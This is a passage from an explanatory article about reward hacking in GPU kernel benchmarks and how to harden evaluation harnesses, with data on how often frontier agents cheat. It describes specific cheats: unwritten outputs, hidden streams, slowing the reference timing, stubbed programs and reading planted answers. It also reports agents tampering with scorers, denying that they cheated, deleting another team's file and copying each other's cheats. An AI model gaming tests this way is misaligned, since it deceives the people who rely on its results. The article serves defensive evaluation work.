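The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100. If its precision and recall were equal, about a third of the commands it flagged were normal, and it missed about a third of the cheating ones. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 61.47, and every other model scored below 53. Some of these flagged many normal commands, while others flagged few but missed much of the cheating.

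A finished kernel is usually one file, so judging it should be more like the task in EvilGenie than the one in HackBench. But the file may not show how the agent wrote it. To find out whether the agent read a hidden test or edited the harness at, say, step 140, a judge has to search the whole log.

### Testing the harness with known cheats

Organizers can also submit cheats themselves. KernelBench keeps three cheating kernels among its unit tests, the small automatic tests that developers run after changing their code. All three claim to multiply square matrices:

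- One reserves memory for the output and writes nothing to it.
- Another overwrites the inputs with zeros and returns zeros.
- The last does the multiplication correctly, but on a second stream.

The harness has to mark the two wrong answers as incorrect and print its tenfold-speedup warning for the hidden stream. If a later change to the harness reopens one of these holes, the developers find out before anyone's search exploits it. Because all three kernels are known to cheat, the tests can't show whether the harness wrongly flags honest kernels, so a good suite would also include some unusual honest ones.

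In the version that KernelBench first adopted, the stream test passes only if the warning appears, and the warning appears only if the clock has missed the work. If a developer improved the clock so that it waited for every stream, the kernel's true time would be unremarkable, so no warning would appear and the test would fail. It would be better for the test to accept either a warning or a time close to an independent measurement.

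Organizers can also plant an opportunity to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds exploits to a set of tasks that agents complete by typing terminal commands. A script can detect when an agent uses an exploit, without relying on a judge. A kernel harness could similarly leave a false `expected` array on the call stack, with a recognizable pattern of errors in it. Code like o3's would find the array and return it. Legitimate kernels have no reason to read the array, so false accusations should be very rare, but this method catches only agents that try to use the planted array.

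### Attacking the harness with an AI model

Testing a harness with known cheats finds only known flaws. To look for others, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted past incidents into eight recurring kinds of flaw and built BenchJack, a system that directs coding agents to audit benchmarks (*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*).

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 terminal tasks from five benchmarks. They told three frontier models to pass each task's tests without doing the task, and didn't show them the tests. The models succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). For example, an agent asked to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions instead replaced the program that lists the resolutions with a script that prints the three expected lines. An AI judge separated the cheats from honest solutions. The researchers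 checked its verdicts by hand in the first 49 hackable tasks and found no honest solutions marked as cheats. Because the models were told to cheat, the 16% doesn't measure how often models cheat unprompted.

The researchers then automated the repairs, in a loop with three roles:

1. A hacker reads the harness's code and tries, up to three times, to get a high score without doing the task.
2. A fixer changes the harness to block the successful attack.
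3. A solver tries the task honestly. If the changed harness rejects its solution, the loop discards the change.

Fixers working on different tasks also share any repair that applies to more than one.

On KernelBench, the loop ran for about 24 hours on the 100 single-operation tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. The fixers produced many of the defenses that earlier sections recommend, including separate processes for the reference and the candidate, waits for every stream, strict checks on output types and unpredictable seeds.

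Reading the harness helped the hacker. In one task, the hacker noticed that the speedup is the reference's time divided by the candidate's, so it could cheat by slowing down the reference. Its code searched memory for the reference and made it do pointless matrix multiplications, for a reported speedup of 93,862×. A hacker that couldn't read the harness never came up with this idea in 49 attempts at the same task.

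To test the repairs, the researchers had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, write 133 kernels based on 15 published exploits and 49 based on its own ideas. An attack counted as successful if the harness reported a speedup of at least 12×.

| Version of the harness | Published exploits that worked | The model's own attacks that worked | Honest kernels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
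| Final repairs as written | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final repairs after loosening | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The repairs at first blocked every honest kernel as well. To save effort, the researchers had used KernelBench's reference solution in place of an AI solver. That solution never calls `load_inline`, PyTorch's standard function for compiling a custom kernel, so the loop did not detect that the fixers had broken it. The researchers then had the fixer loosen two of the defences. Results were similar with Claude Opus 4.7. Its own attacks fell from 61% to 0%, and the loosened harness accepted 92% of its honest kernels.

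Loosening the harness could have reopened the holes. After five of the run's 14 rounds, the strict harness stopped all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks, but the loosened version let 61% of them through. At that stage, much of the protection came from rules that rejected everything. By round eight, the other repairs were enough without those rules.

The 0% is less reassuring than it looks, for two reasons. The 12× threshold excludes moderate cheats, such as GPU MODE's combined launch, which gained 3.88×. The researchers also generated the attacks once and replayed the same kernels against each version of the harness, so Gemini 3.1 Pro could not adapt. The loop's own hacker, which could read every new version, was still finding exploits when the run ended. An optimizing agent that gets a score after each attempt has more chance to adapt than Gemini did, but less than the hacker.

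Repairs were less effective on Terminal Bench, where each task has its own tests. Across 77 tasks, the success rate of the stronger model's own attacks fell from 39% to 17%, and that of exploits devised by people fell from 50% to 39%. The share of honest solutions that the harness accepted also fell, from 76% to 65%. Some tasks could not be repaired. For example, a test inside a container can't detect whether an agent securely overwrote a file or merely deleted it.

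### How often current agents cheat

SOL-ExecBench's figure of 14.5% comes from agents searching hard for speed. Rates vary widely on other kinds of task. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 frontier models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts and found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. The UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

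The newest results are more encouraging. In early December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of model behaviour, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with reward hacking rates for 20 models. These are some of them, including four that come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
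|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. But a new release doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since Gray Swan published its report on Gemini 4 Hydrogen only in November.

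The test described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. It counts tampering with a scorer and other improper ways of completing a task. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The published rate is an average over the scenarios, so a model that cheated a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. If that one scenario resembled a kernel search, 0.8% would be badly misleading. In METR's tests, o3's cheating rate varied widely between kinds of task.

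### Whether better behaviour makes hardening unnecessary

On December 6, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) carried the line "The end of reward hacking?" The risk from deliberate cheating may now be quite low for someone who asks GPT-6.2 Astra for a single kernel and then reads it. The risk is higher in a search, which makes many attempts and keeps the best. If each of 1,000 versions independently had a 0.8% chance of cheating, the search would produce about eight cheats, and almost certainly at least one. Even at one in 10,000, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one cheat, which could well have the top score.

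Good behaviour also doesn't prevent accidents. An honest agent can forget to write part of an output, record an empty CUDA graph, or overflow shared memory as Wafer's did. A search will keep the result if the harness rewards it. A public leaderboard has to accept entries from every model, including those at the bottom of the table.

Telling a model not to cheat helps only partly. Kouremetis gave 22 models increasingly strict instructions against cheating, and the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more when warned. The cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure, which for a kernel benchmark would be the harness.

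The harness can also change the model's behaviour if the model trains on its scores. InternetUA describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. A developer who relaxes a training harness because the current model is honest might end up with a less honest model.

Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Rejection was a weak deterrent, since 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely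 to cheat on a new problem with an empty record, where 70% did so, compared with 32% of agents who had seen no earlier work.

Kernel searches share work in a similar way. Sakana's system showed its models earlier kernels, and SOL-ExecBench's optimizer gives every valid solution from one round to the agents in the next. If a detector finds a cheat in such an archive, the search should delete it rather than just label it as rejected. It should also delete any later versions that copied the trick, and continue with new agents that have never seen it.
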